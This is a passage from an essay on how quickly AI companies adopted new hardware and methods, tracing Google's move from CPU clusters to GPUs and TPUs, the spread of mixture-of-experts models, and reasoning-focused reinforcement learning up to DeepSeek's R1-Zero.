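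The start-up might also lack the chips to run its model. A minimill has no more work to do on a steel bar after selling it, but an AI company has to run its model every time a customer asks a question. Suppose a start-up trains a model for $10 million and then spends $5 a month on computing for each user. With 100 million users, it would need $6 billion of computing a year. It would probably have to rent much of this from the companies it was trying to displace, which have also reserved chip production years ahead. The problem would mostly disappear if the method also needed little compute to run.

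An AI entrant with enough chips could grow much faster than Nucor did, because it can copy a model in minutes and does not have to build a mill for each region. The incumbents could also respond faster. No plant in Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's data switched technologies, but a company with a data center could start running the entrant's method as soon as it learned how the method worked. Nucor had years to establish itself in each product before the large steelmakers responded, while an AI start-up might have only as long as it could keep its method secret.

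## Google, 2011–2015: from CPU clusters to GPUs and its own chips

In 2012, Google owned a very large fleet of ordinary servers and had just written software to train neural networks on them. That year, three researchers at the University of Toronto showed how well GPUs could train such networks. By the end of 2015, Google had hired all three, ordered tens of thousands of GPUs and installed a chip of its own design. Its old servers influenced what it tried first, but they seem to have delayed the switch to new hardware by only a year or two.

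### Spare servers and DistBelief

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centers from 2006. The company decided against them because few applications would benefit, and spare capacity on its existing servers could run those almost for free, and "it's hard to improve on free". The decision fits the replacement rule, because Google would have had to pay for GPUs, while the avoidable cost of the spare servers was close to zero.

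In 2011 and 2012, a small team at Google wrote DistBelief, a program for training neural networks too large for one machine. It split a neural network across several servers and sent data between them only where a connection ran from one server to another. It also trained several copies of the neural network at once on different parts of the data. Each copy fetched the latest weights from a central store, computed changes to them, and sent the changes back without waiting for the other copies. A slow server therefore delayed only its own copy, which made the method suitable for ordinary machines on an ordinary computer network.

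DistBelief's best-known experiment appeared at a conference in 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on images from 10 million YouTube videos, without labeling what the images showed. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. One artificial neuron learned to respond to human faces. Its output distinguished pictures with faces from pictures without them with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for answering "no face" every time. The network also learned to respond to cats, the result most people remember.

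### Google's argument against GPUs

The team had reasons for preferring CPUs besides owning so many. Google wanted to train networks with billions of weights. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) called GPUs a significant advance for networks of modest size, but objected that a GPU typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. If a network did not fit, the GPU spent much of its time waiting for data from the rest of the machine, so researchers often shrank their networks or their data.

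The paper also compares the two kinds of hardware on a speech-recognition network with 42 million weights. Google's large cluster reached the same accuracy as a single GPU in less than a tenth of the time, but the comparison set no limit on how many machines the cluster could use.

Splitting a network across CPU servers was also wasteful. The largest image network ran about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15 percent of what it could do alone. The speech network ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and adding more slowed it down. A company can tolerate this waste if it has idle servers, but would probably look for an alternative if it had to buy them.

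The team knew about GPUs when it chose CPU clusters. Andrew Ng, who worked on both Google papers, had co-written a paper in 2009 on training networks with GPUs.

### Two gaming cards and three servers

Researchers at the University of Toronto had been using GPUs since about the same time. DiMarco (2023), a university staff member, recalls that GPUs made machine learning about 30 times faster than it was on the multiprocessor CPU machines of the day. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network, later known as AlexNet, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in about six days.

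AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. No other team entered a neural network. AlexNet's error rate was 16 percent, compared with more than 25 percent for the winners of the two previous years, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019).

AlexNet had about 60 million weights, less than a tenth as many as Google's network, and fit on two GPUs. Google's engineers had been right that GPUs limited the size of a network, but they seem to have overestimated how much size mattered at the time.

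The limit on size was also soon overcome. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, spread networks over many GPUs in several servers. Ng was again one of the researchers, and the new system competed with one he had helped to create. Three servers with four gaming GPUs each could train a network of a billion weights in a couple of days, and 16 servers trained one with over 11 billion weights in about three days.

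The bigger network was slightly worse at recognizing faces and cats. Its best neuron for faces scored 86.5 percent, compared with 88.2 percent in a network of 1.8 billion weights, and its best neuron for cats scored 69.4 percent, compared with 73 percent. Coates and colleagues admitted that they had not yet found a method that made good use of so many weights.

Coates and colleagues also had to work to get the speed. Their first code for the main calculation ran at 300 billion operations a second, on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network slightly, so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications, which ran two to three times as fast. A method that runs poorly on a chip may therefore need only a small redesign. But this was also a mild form of the hardware lottery, because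 they chose part of the network's structure to suit the hardware. Google's team had done the same when it connected each neuron to a small region of the image, partly to reduce traffic between servers.

### What the experiments cost

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* cites Wired's figures of about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the GPU system. The second figure probably refers to the three servers, since 16 servers with 64 GPUs could hardly have cost so little. Parrish's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain* reports Nvidia's claim that 12 GPUs could match Google's cluster at a hundredth of the cost and energy, but Nvidia was selling the GPUs. A later press release carried by DigiTimes put the cost of Google's cluster at "millions of dollars" and its power use at 600,000 watts.

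Google already owned the servers and could use them for something else after the three-day experiment, so none of these figures is what the experiment cost it. If the servers would otherwise have been idle, the main avoidable cost was electricity. Running them at 600,000 watts for three days would use 43,200 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $3,000 at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a single experiment, that was cheaper than buying $20,000 of new equipment, but the GPUs would have paid for themselves after about seven such experiments.

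It made sense for Google to begin on CPUs, but not to stay on them once training became routine. Moving off them would have saved money even sooner if other teams at Google had wanted the CPU servers.

### Why GPUs were better

A table by Jouppi and colleagues lists the specifications of servers that Google could install in 2015 and adds up the chips in each one. It includes the TPU, the chip Google designed for itself.

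| | CPU server | GPU server | TPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Peak arithmetic, trillions of operations a second | 2.6 | 22.4 | 368, in 8-bit whole numbers only |
| Data read from memory, gigabytes a second | 102 | 1,280 | 136 |
| Power when busy, watts | 455 | 991 | 384 |

The GPU server could do almost nine times as much arithmetic as the CPU server for about twice the electricity. It could also read data from memory more than 12 times as fast.

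Fast GPUs made the connections between servers a bigger problem. Coates and colleagues calculated that a GPU could process an image in milliseconds, while copying a neural network's 250 million weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. They used InfiniBand, a type of connection common in supercomputers, which could make the same copy in about a seventh of a second at top speed. Coates later said the saving came partly from the GPUs' speed and partly from having "a much smaller system that's much more tightly integrated" (quoted in *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That’ll Supercharge AI* (2015)).

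Google's fleet lacked GPUs and fast links between servers. DistBelief had compensated by running many machines asynchronously, but software could not give a CPU server the memory bandwidth of a GPU.

### Hiring AlexNet's authors and buying GPUs

Google first responded by hiring Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who had formed a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it at the end of 2012. According to *Google's $4 Trillion Mistake?* (Alastair, 2025), Google won with $44 million, although Baidu had offered more.

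According to Alastair's newsletter summary of an episode of the business podcast Acquired, Krizhevsky arrived at Google in 2013 and was shocked to find everything running on CPUs. He bought a GPU at a local electronics store, put it in a closet and started training networks on it. By spring 2014, Jeff Dean and John Giannandrea, who led much of Google's AI work, wanted to order 40,000 Nvidia GPUs for $130 million. The finance department tried to stop the order, but Larry Page, then the chief executive, approved it himself.

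This is the only internal resistance described in much detail, and the account comes second-hand from a summary that gets several people's names wrong. The amounts are plausible, though. They work out to $3,250 per GPU, and according to another listener's notes on the podcast, *[Acquired] Google* (2025), the order was 3.25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which implies revenue of $4 billion. Neither account explains why the finance department objected. It may have wanted to get more use out of the CPU servers, or just been reluctant to spend $130 million on something new.

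The order was large for Nvidia, but it came to less than 2 percent of the roughly $7 billion Google had spent on capital equipment in 2013. Alphabet now spends the cost of that order about every six hours.

### The TPU

Running a trained network for hundreds of millions of people threatened to cost Google far more than training it. By the middle of 2012, DistBelief had helped produce a much more accurate speech recognizer. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google estimated in 2013 that its data centers would have to double their computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a range of two to three times the whole fleet.

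The Register's *Revealed* (2017) puts the cost of doubling Google's data centers at perhaps $15 billion, based on 15 major sites at about $1 billion each. Dean says it would also have taken a long time, because Google would have had to pour concrete and sign contracts for wind power. He admits the estimate assumed a bold increase in how much people would use speech recognition.

This investment was for expansion, so the servers Google already owned gave CPUs no advantage. Hooker's estimate for designing a next-generation chip goes up to $80 million, about half a percent of $15 billion. Google would also have had to pay for manufacturing, but the new chip could be a good investment even if it replaced only a small part of the planned expansion.

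Google bought GPUs for training and started a high-priority project to design its own chip for running trained networks. The goal was ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs. The first chips were working in data centers in 2015, fifteen months after the engineers began the design.

Google saved time by designing the TPU to fit its existing servers. The chip sat on a card that went into a slot meant for a disk drive, and the server's CPU sent it instructions. The TPU could run networks that engineers had written for CPUs and GPUs. The existing servers therefore made the change easier in one way, because Google could add TPUs without building new data centers.

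The TPU ran Google's neural networks on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU of the time, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The GPU was only slightly faster than the CPU at these tasks, because GPUs work best when they process hundreds of requests together, and Google could not collect that many while users waited for an answer. It was therefore reasonable for Google to keep running trained networks on CPUs until the TPU arrived, even though GPUs were much better for training.

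The hurry also left the first TPU with slow memory, as the table shows, and four of the six networks in the test spent much of their time waiting for it. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the GPU's type of memory would have roughly tripled the chip's speed.

Google moved training to its own chips later. In a 2025 talk, Jouppi recalled that Google was still training on CPUs and GPUs when it planned the second TPU. That chip connected directly to neighboring chips through links 50 times as fast as Ethernet, which gave Google a tightly connected system like the one Coates and colleagues had assembled from parts.

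### How much the CPU fleet slowed Google down

Google did delay adopting GPUs for training. Their benefits were clear to specialists by 2009 and to everyone in the field after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in autumn 2012, but Google didn't place its large order until about a year and a half later. When Krizhevsky joined, he had to shop for a GPU himself, although the company could have bought thousands.

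Sunk capital probably explains part of this. Free servers encouraged Google to write DistBelief for CPUs, and switching to GPUs then meant replacing a working system. But Google had other reasons to wait. Its servers needed memory that could detect and correct its own errors, and Jouppi and colleagues rejected some Nvidia GPUs for lacking it. A university could tolerate an occasional wrong number more easily than a search engine could. Engineers also needed time to write software for GPUs, as Coates and colleagues had found. A fair guess is that owning the CPU fleet delayed Google's switch to GPUs for training by a year or so. It seems to have caused almost no delay in adopting new hardware for running finished networks, since Google started work on a new chip soon after it saw that CPUs would be too expensive.

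Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow. The blog post *Google DistBelief paper* (2017) describes DistBelief as long surpassed because, unlike TensorFlow, it could not train networks across many GPUs. Some of its ideas remained in use. Dean explains that a 16-bit number format, which Google first used to reduce traffic between DistBelief's servers, became the main format in the second and third TPUs. The engineers' experience with very large networks was useful on any hardware.

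Google could change quickly partly because it had nothing to write off. Its CPU servers kept running search, advertising, email and YouTube, and it added GPUs and TPUs alongside them. The new chips also cost little compared with the company's other spending. Its engineers kept using the same basic learning method, whereas a company that had to change both its chips and its learning method would have more to relearn.

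### Which of these conditions hold today

The large AI companies are still expanding, so they could again add new machines without scrapping old ones. Like Google in 2013, they also face enormous bills for future capacity, which gives them a strong reason to adopt anything that makes each answer cheaper.

They could also easily afford a first trial. If Alphabet ordered ten times as much new hardware as it did in spring 2014, the cost of $1.3 billion would be less than 1 percent of its expected capital spending for 2026. An objection from the finance department would probably be easier to overcome than it was in 2014.

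The biggest difference is that CPU servers were easier to reuse than accelerators would be. In 2014, a CPU server that no longer trained networks could go back to serving web pages. An accelerator that no longer ran transformers could do scientific computing, but that market is much too small to absorb millions of chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google alone has well over a million Nvidia GPUs, in addition to its TPUs. Unless customers kept paying to use transformers, a switch to different chips would leave Google with far more surplus equipment than the switch from CPUs did.

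New chips may also be harder to install than the TPU was, because of the power and cooling they need. According to Dean, a company that wants its own chip has to guess what researchers will be doing two to five years ahead.

Google's first guess turned out well. In July 2016, about 90 percent of the TPU's work came from two older kinds of network, one of which was the standard design for language before the transformer. The transformer also relies on multiplying matrices, so Google could keep developing the same type of chip when language models changed design. A brain-like method that used different arithmetic would not give Google that advantage.

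## Mixture-of-experts, 2017–2025: from paper to standard design

Unlike Google's move from CPUs to TPUs, which changed the chips but kept the learning method, mixture-of-experts changed the design of the model and ran on accelerators that companies already owned. It took seven to eight years to go from the first large-scale paper to the standard design for language models, although under the replacement rule an owner should adopt a cheaper method at once if it runs well on existing machines.

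### How the design works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, made up of a few large matrices, processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

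The idea of mixing expert networks dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put up to thousands of experts inside a larger network and used only a handful at a time. They wrote the layer's output as a weighted sum:

y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the share that expert i contributes. The router multiplies x by a small matrix to get a score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and sets every other expert's share to zero, so the computer can skip those experts.

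Suppose four experts score 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2, so the first and third experts process the token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, divides each selected score by their total, here 0.8. The output is then 75 percent of the first expert's result plus 25 percent of the third's.

The size of such a model can be misleading because only some of its parameters, or internal weights, process any single token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these active parameters from the total. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines how much arithmetic it does.

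DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers use mixture-of-experts. In each of these layers, a router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, based on the matrix sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The experts therefore account for about 656 billion of the total parameters and 23 billion of the active ones.

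| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Attention and everything else | 15 billion | 14 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which is dense and smaller at 405 billion parameters, needs 2,448 billion.

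The mixture-of-experts design only loosely resembles the human brain, which uses different regions for different tasks, though Nvidia's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* compares the two. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialized by subject and found that the model sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to mostly the same experts. The model also still learns by backpropagation, so the design is not a brain-like learning method.

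### What it cost on existing clusters

Shazeer and colleagues tested their design on a standard collection of about 829 million words. After the same number of passes through the text, the model of theirs that needed the least computation predicted the next word slightly better than the best earlier model, with only 6 percent of the arithmetic. It trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 59 hours on 32 for the earlier model, and so used 13 percent of the GPU time. GPU time fell less than arithmetic partly because each GPU did about a third fewer operations a second.

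The GPUs ran slowly partly because the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Those experts then learn faster, so the router sends them even more tokens, while the chips that hold the other experts sit mostly idle.

Even a perfectly balanced router leaves each expert with few tokens. If a batch has 8,192 tokens and each goes to eight of 256 experts, each expert gets only 256 tokens. The chip then uses each weight it fetches for fewer tokens than it would in a dense model, which wastes some of its computing capacity.

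The experts are also spread across different chips because no single chip can hold them all, so in every mixture-of-experts layer, tokens must be sent to their experts and back. DeepSeek found that this traffic would take about as long as the calculations.

Mixture-of-experts models also need memory for experts that are idle at any given moment. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. With a common training method that stores 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs almost 8 tebibytes of memory. Nvidia's B200 GPU has 185 gibibytes, so it takes at least 44 of them just to hold the model. A dense model with 23 billion parameters does the same arithmetic per token and would fit on two.

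Training could also become unstable, meaning that the model's predictions suddenly get much worse and may not recover. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) attributes this to the router's abrupt choices between experts and reports that low-precision numbers could make it worse.

### Fixes in software

Engineers eased most of these problems without new chips. To balance the load, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the router used some experts too much. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also capped the number of tokens each expert could take. If both of a token's experts were full, the token skipped the layer.

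A strong penalty can make the model worse, because it pushes tokens toward experts that suit them less well. DeepSeek therefore relied mainly on a different method, which adds a small number to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After each training step, the method lowers that number if the expert had too many tokens and raises it if the expert had too few. The number affects which experts process a token but not how much each contributes. DeepSeek-V3 skipped no tokens during training.

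Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches from all their GPUs to give each expert more tokens. Fedus and colleagues reduced traffic by sending each token to just one expert. DeepSeek sent each token to eight experts but limited them to at most four servers, because the links inside a server were about three times as fast as those between servers. It also had each GPU process one group of tokens while sending or receiving another. This hid nearly all the communication delay, but it took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

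Fedus and colleagues tested three ways of storing numbers to make training more stable. Their model trained steadily at 1,160 examples a second with 32-bit numbers throughout, but failed to learn when they switched to 16-bit numbers, which raised the speed to 1,390. Using 32 bits inside the router and 16 bits elsewhere kept training stable at the faster speed. One of their two largest models still became unstable at times. Almost four years later, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers and reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model during training.

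Programming became easier too. Lepikhin and colleagues extended Google's compiler so that a researcher could write a model as if for a single huge chip, add a few notes on how to divide it, and leave the rest to the compiler. Previously, dividing a model in a new way took a lot of manual work.

Software did less to reduce the memory that mixture-of-experts models need. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space, but every expert must still be loaded. DeepSeek generated text with DeepSeek-V3 on groups of at least 320 GPUs, which makes sense only for a company with many users sharing each group.

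### Larger groups of linked chips

Later hardware made it easier to move data between experts on different GPUs. In the servers that DeepSeek used, fast links joined only eight GPUs, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 in one rack.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how network speed limits the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 can answer a user. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Over the 50-gigabyte-a-second network between ordinary servers, sending the tokens one way and the results back takes 121 microseconds per layer. With two groups of tokens taking turns through 61 layers, each user gets a new token every 14.8 milliseconds, or 67 a second. At the rack's 900 gigabytes a second, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are theoretical ceilings that ignore other delays.

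Nvidia says leading mixture-of-experts models run ten times as fast on its NVL72 rack as on its previous generation of servers. That figure comes from advertising for the rack, and some of the gain must come from better chips rather than better links between them. The new hardware has not removed every problem, since Wojdyla's team trained on NVL72 racks and still dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments.

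DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for some of these improvements in its technical report, including a separate processor to handle communication and a single interface for the links within and between servers. But it had already trained the model without them, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links.

### From translation to general language models

The table gives the main dates, starting from the paper by Shazeer and colleagues.

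| Model | Company | Date | Total parameters | Years since the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the first paper | Google | January 2017 | 137 billion | 0 |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | 3.4 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| Mixtral | Mistral | December 2023 | 47 billion | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 7.9 |
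| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400 billion | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | About 120 billion | 8.5 |

Mixture-of-experts already greatly reduced training compute in 2020. GShard's biggest model translated 100 languages into English better than a dense model of 2.3 billion parameters, and training it took 22 TPU core-years instead of 235.5. That model only did translation, but the Switch Transformer, a general language model, also trained up to seven times as fast as a dense one. Its results on practical tests were uneven, however. A version with 395 billion parameters scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while a dense model of 11 billion scored 89.3. The larger model had so far trained on only about half as much text, but a company could reasonably have doubted that faster training would lead to a better product.

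Mixtral, from the French start-up Mistral, was more persuasive. It matched or beat Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on most tests while using 13 billion parameters per token, and Mistral released the weights so that anyone could check the results. A month later, DeepSeek released a small mixture-of-experts model that matched a Llama 2 model using 40 percent as much computation, according to *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024), a survey.

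DeepSeek-V3 then showed that the design worked near the frontier. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of the time. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, but it still alarmed investors a month later. TechInformed, a trade publication, credits DeepSeek's releases with helping to make mixture-of-experts mainstream in 2025.

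### Meta's change of mind

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) says Meta chose a dense transformer over mixture-of-experts "to maximize training stability". Less than nine months later, Meta announced its first mixture-of-experts models in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and said that the design gives higher quality for a fixed amount of training computation.

Caution was understandable for a run as big as Llama 3's. The largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 390 trillion operations a second per GPU, the speed Meta later reported for a Llama 4 model, that would take about 27 million GPU-hours and cost $54 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. If an unstable router had ruined the run halfway through, about half of that would have been wasted. But the safer dense design was expensive too, since DeepSeek-V3 took only about a tenth as many operations and beat Llama 3's largest model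 on most of DeepSeek's tests.

Meta probably chose mixture-of-experts for Llama 4 during 2024, when it could already study Mixtral and DeepSeek's earlier models. Meta's announcement compares Llama 4 with DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to have prompted the switch because it came out only a little over three months before Llama 4. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller ones. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a full pass through Meta's 30 trillion tokens would have taken about seven weeks. If Meta had switched only after DeepSeek-V3 came out, it would have had about seven more weeks to design, test and refine a new family of models.

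Meta's switch to mixture-of-experts may not have gone smoothly. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) cites a report that Meta postponed the launch several times because the models missed its targets, though the article does not attribute the delays to the new design.

### Closed models and the position in 2026

Companies with closed models seldom disclose their architectures. OpenAI left the architecture out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, and the widespread belief that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model is based on leaks. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the design. If the rumor about GPT-4 is true, OpenAI was selling a mixture-of-experts model nine months before Mixtral, and adoption took less time than the release dates of open models suggest.

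Nvidia wrote in late 2025 that nearly all leading models since the start of that year had used mixture-of-experts. It sees much of its customers' work, but it gave evidence only for open models. The ten highest-ranked open models all used the design, as did over 60 percent of the year's open releases.

*From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) traces the growth of open models from Mixtral's eight experts per layer to nearly 900 in a 2026 model with trillions of parameters. Smaller organizations now build such models too. In October, the research institute Ai2 released software for training models in the trillion-parameter range (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). On November 5, the open project Marin finished the main stage of training the model that Wojdyla described. That model uses eight of 384 experts for each token (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

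### Time since invention and time since demonstration

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. Llama 4 came more than eight years after the first paper, but only 16 months after Mixtral. Google also took about 16 months after AlexNet to place its large GPU order. Meta's decision took less than 16 months, because that period includes the time needed to build and train the models.

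Much of the time before Mixtral went into making the design work. The 2017 version suited an older kind of network, and researchers still had to adapt it to the transformer, stabilize it and write the software to divide it among chips. Few groups outside Google published work on this at a comparable scale, which probably slowed progress. Once solutions to the main problems were published, other companies could copy them in a fraction of the time.

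That second step depended on Mistral and DeepSeek releasing their weights and describing their methods. If they had kept both secret, Meta would have known that a rival had a cheaper model without knowing why, and might have taken much longer to find out.

### Whether sunk capital caused the delay

The accelerators were hardly an obstacle. Shazeer and colleagues used ordinary GPUs, and Fedus and colleagues designed their model for chips built to multiply dense matrices. Google developed mixture-of-experts while it owned a large fleet of TPUs. Meta did not have to write off any GPUs to switch, and its smallest Llama 4 model can run on one H100. Mistral and DeepSeek succeeded without racks like the NVL72, so existing clusters were not the main problem.

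Hardware may have caused some delay indirectly. Fedus and colleagues wrote that few people used sparse models because the success of dense ones had weakened the motivation to try anything else. They attributed that success partly to dense models and chips developing together, citing Hooker's essay on the hardware lottery. The early results of Shazeer and colleagues fit this explanation, since their GPUs ran at only about two thirds of the usual speed. But even at that speed, the new design saved most of the machine time, so a poor match with the hardware cannot be the only reason so few people used sparse models.

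Owning many chips may also have made saving computation less urgent, though this influence is weaker than it seems. Meta could use ten times as much computation as DeepSeek, which had far fewer GPUs and more reason to economize. But Meta could have used any computation it saved to train a better model on the same machines, as it did a year later.

Sunk spending on equipment probably accounts for very little of the delay, and the fit between dense models and existing chips for perhaps a year or two. The rest came from unsolved engineering problems and doubt about whether the results would hold up in a large general model.

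## Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding written reasoning that ends in a verifiably correct answer. It spread far faster than mixture-of-experts. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, and within about five months DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, xAI and Anthropic had released their own.

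### The training loop

The method starts from a transformer that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A checking program compares each answer with the known one or, if the problem is to write code, runs the code on test cases. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that attempts that scored above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely. The loop repeats with the updated model.

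In reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out worked solutions, but a program has to be able to check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, describes training on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. In mathematics, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, and there was a separate reward for using the required format.

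DeepSeek calculates how strongly each attempt should count from its group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same question. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. If the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the other possible results, ignoring the reward for format.

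| Correct attempts out of four | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | No signal | No signal |

A correct answer therefore gets more weight when it is rare. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need harder problems as the model improves.

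The algorithm also limits how fast the model changes. It divides an attempt's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it, and stops rewarding further increases once that ratio passes a set limit. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

DeepSeek had published this algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. The usual method trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt would do. DeepSeek used the group's average score instead, which saved a lot of computing. The gains were modest at first. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

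### From o1-preview to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI announced much larger gains. It tested its models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high school students. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent of the problems on average, while o1, the full version of the new model, solved 74 percent. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

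Rivals needed little more than the knowledge that it worked. The table lists each company's first reasoning model.

| Company | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ | November 27, 2024 | 76 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | February 19, 2025 | 160 |
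| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

DeepSeek (2024) announced that its preview matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. The dates for Alibaba and Google are from the software developer Simon Willison's *QwQ* (2024) and *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024), and the last two are from xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) and Anthropic. Willison thought Alibaba's model was clearly inspired by o1 (*QwQ*), and Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, wrote that Google used techniques pioneered by o1.

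Some of these releases were unfinished: Google called its model experimental, and xAI was still training its own. The companies also had a head start, as DeepSeek's earlier paper shows. The five months therefore measure how quickly companies could apply a partly familiar technique to their best models after a rival had shown it was worthwhile.

The companies with the most chips were not always the fastest to release reasoning models. DeepSeek, which had trained DeepSeek-V3 on only 2,048 GPUs, was the first to follow OpenAI with one. Meta had far more GPUs, but in late February 2025 its Llama models and Mistral's were the only big families still without an official reasoning model, according to Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025).

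### R1-Zero

DeepSeek made the method much easier to copy in January 2025 by describing R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero. It made R1-Zero by applying the training loop directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

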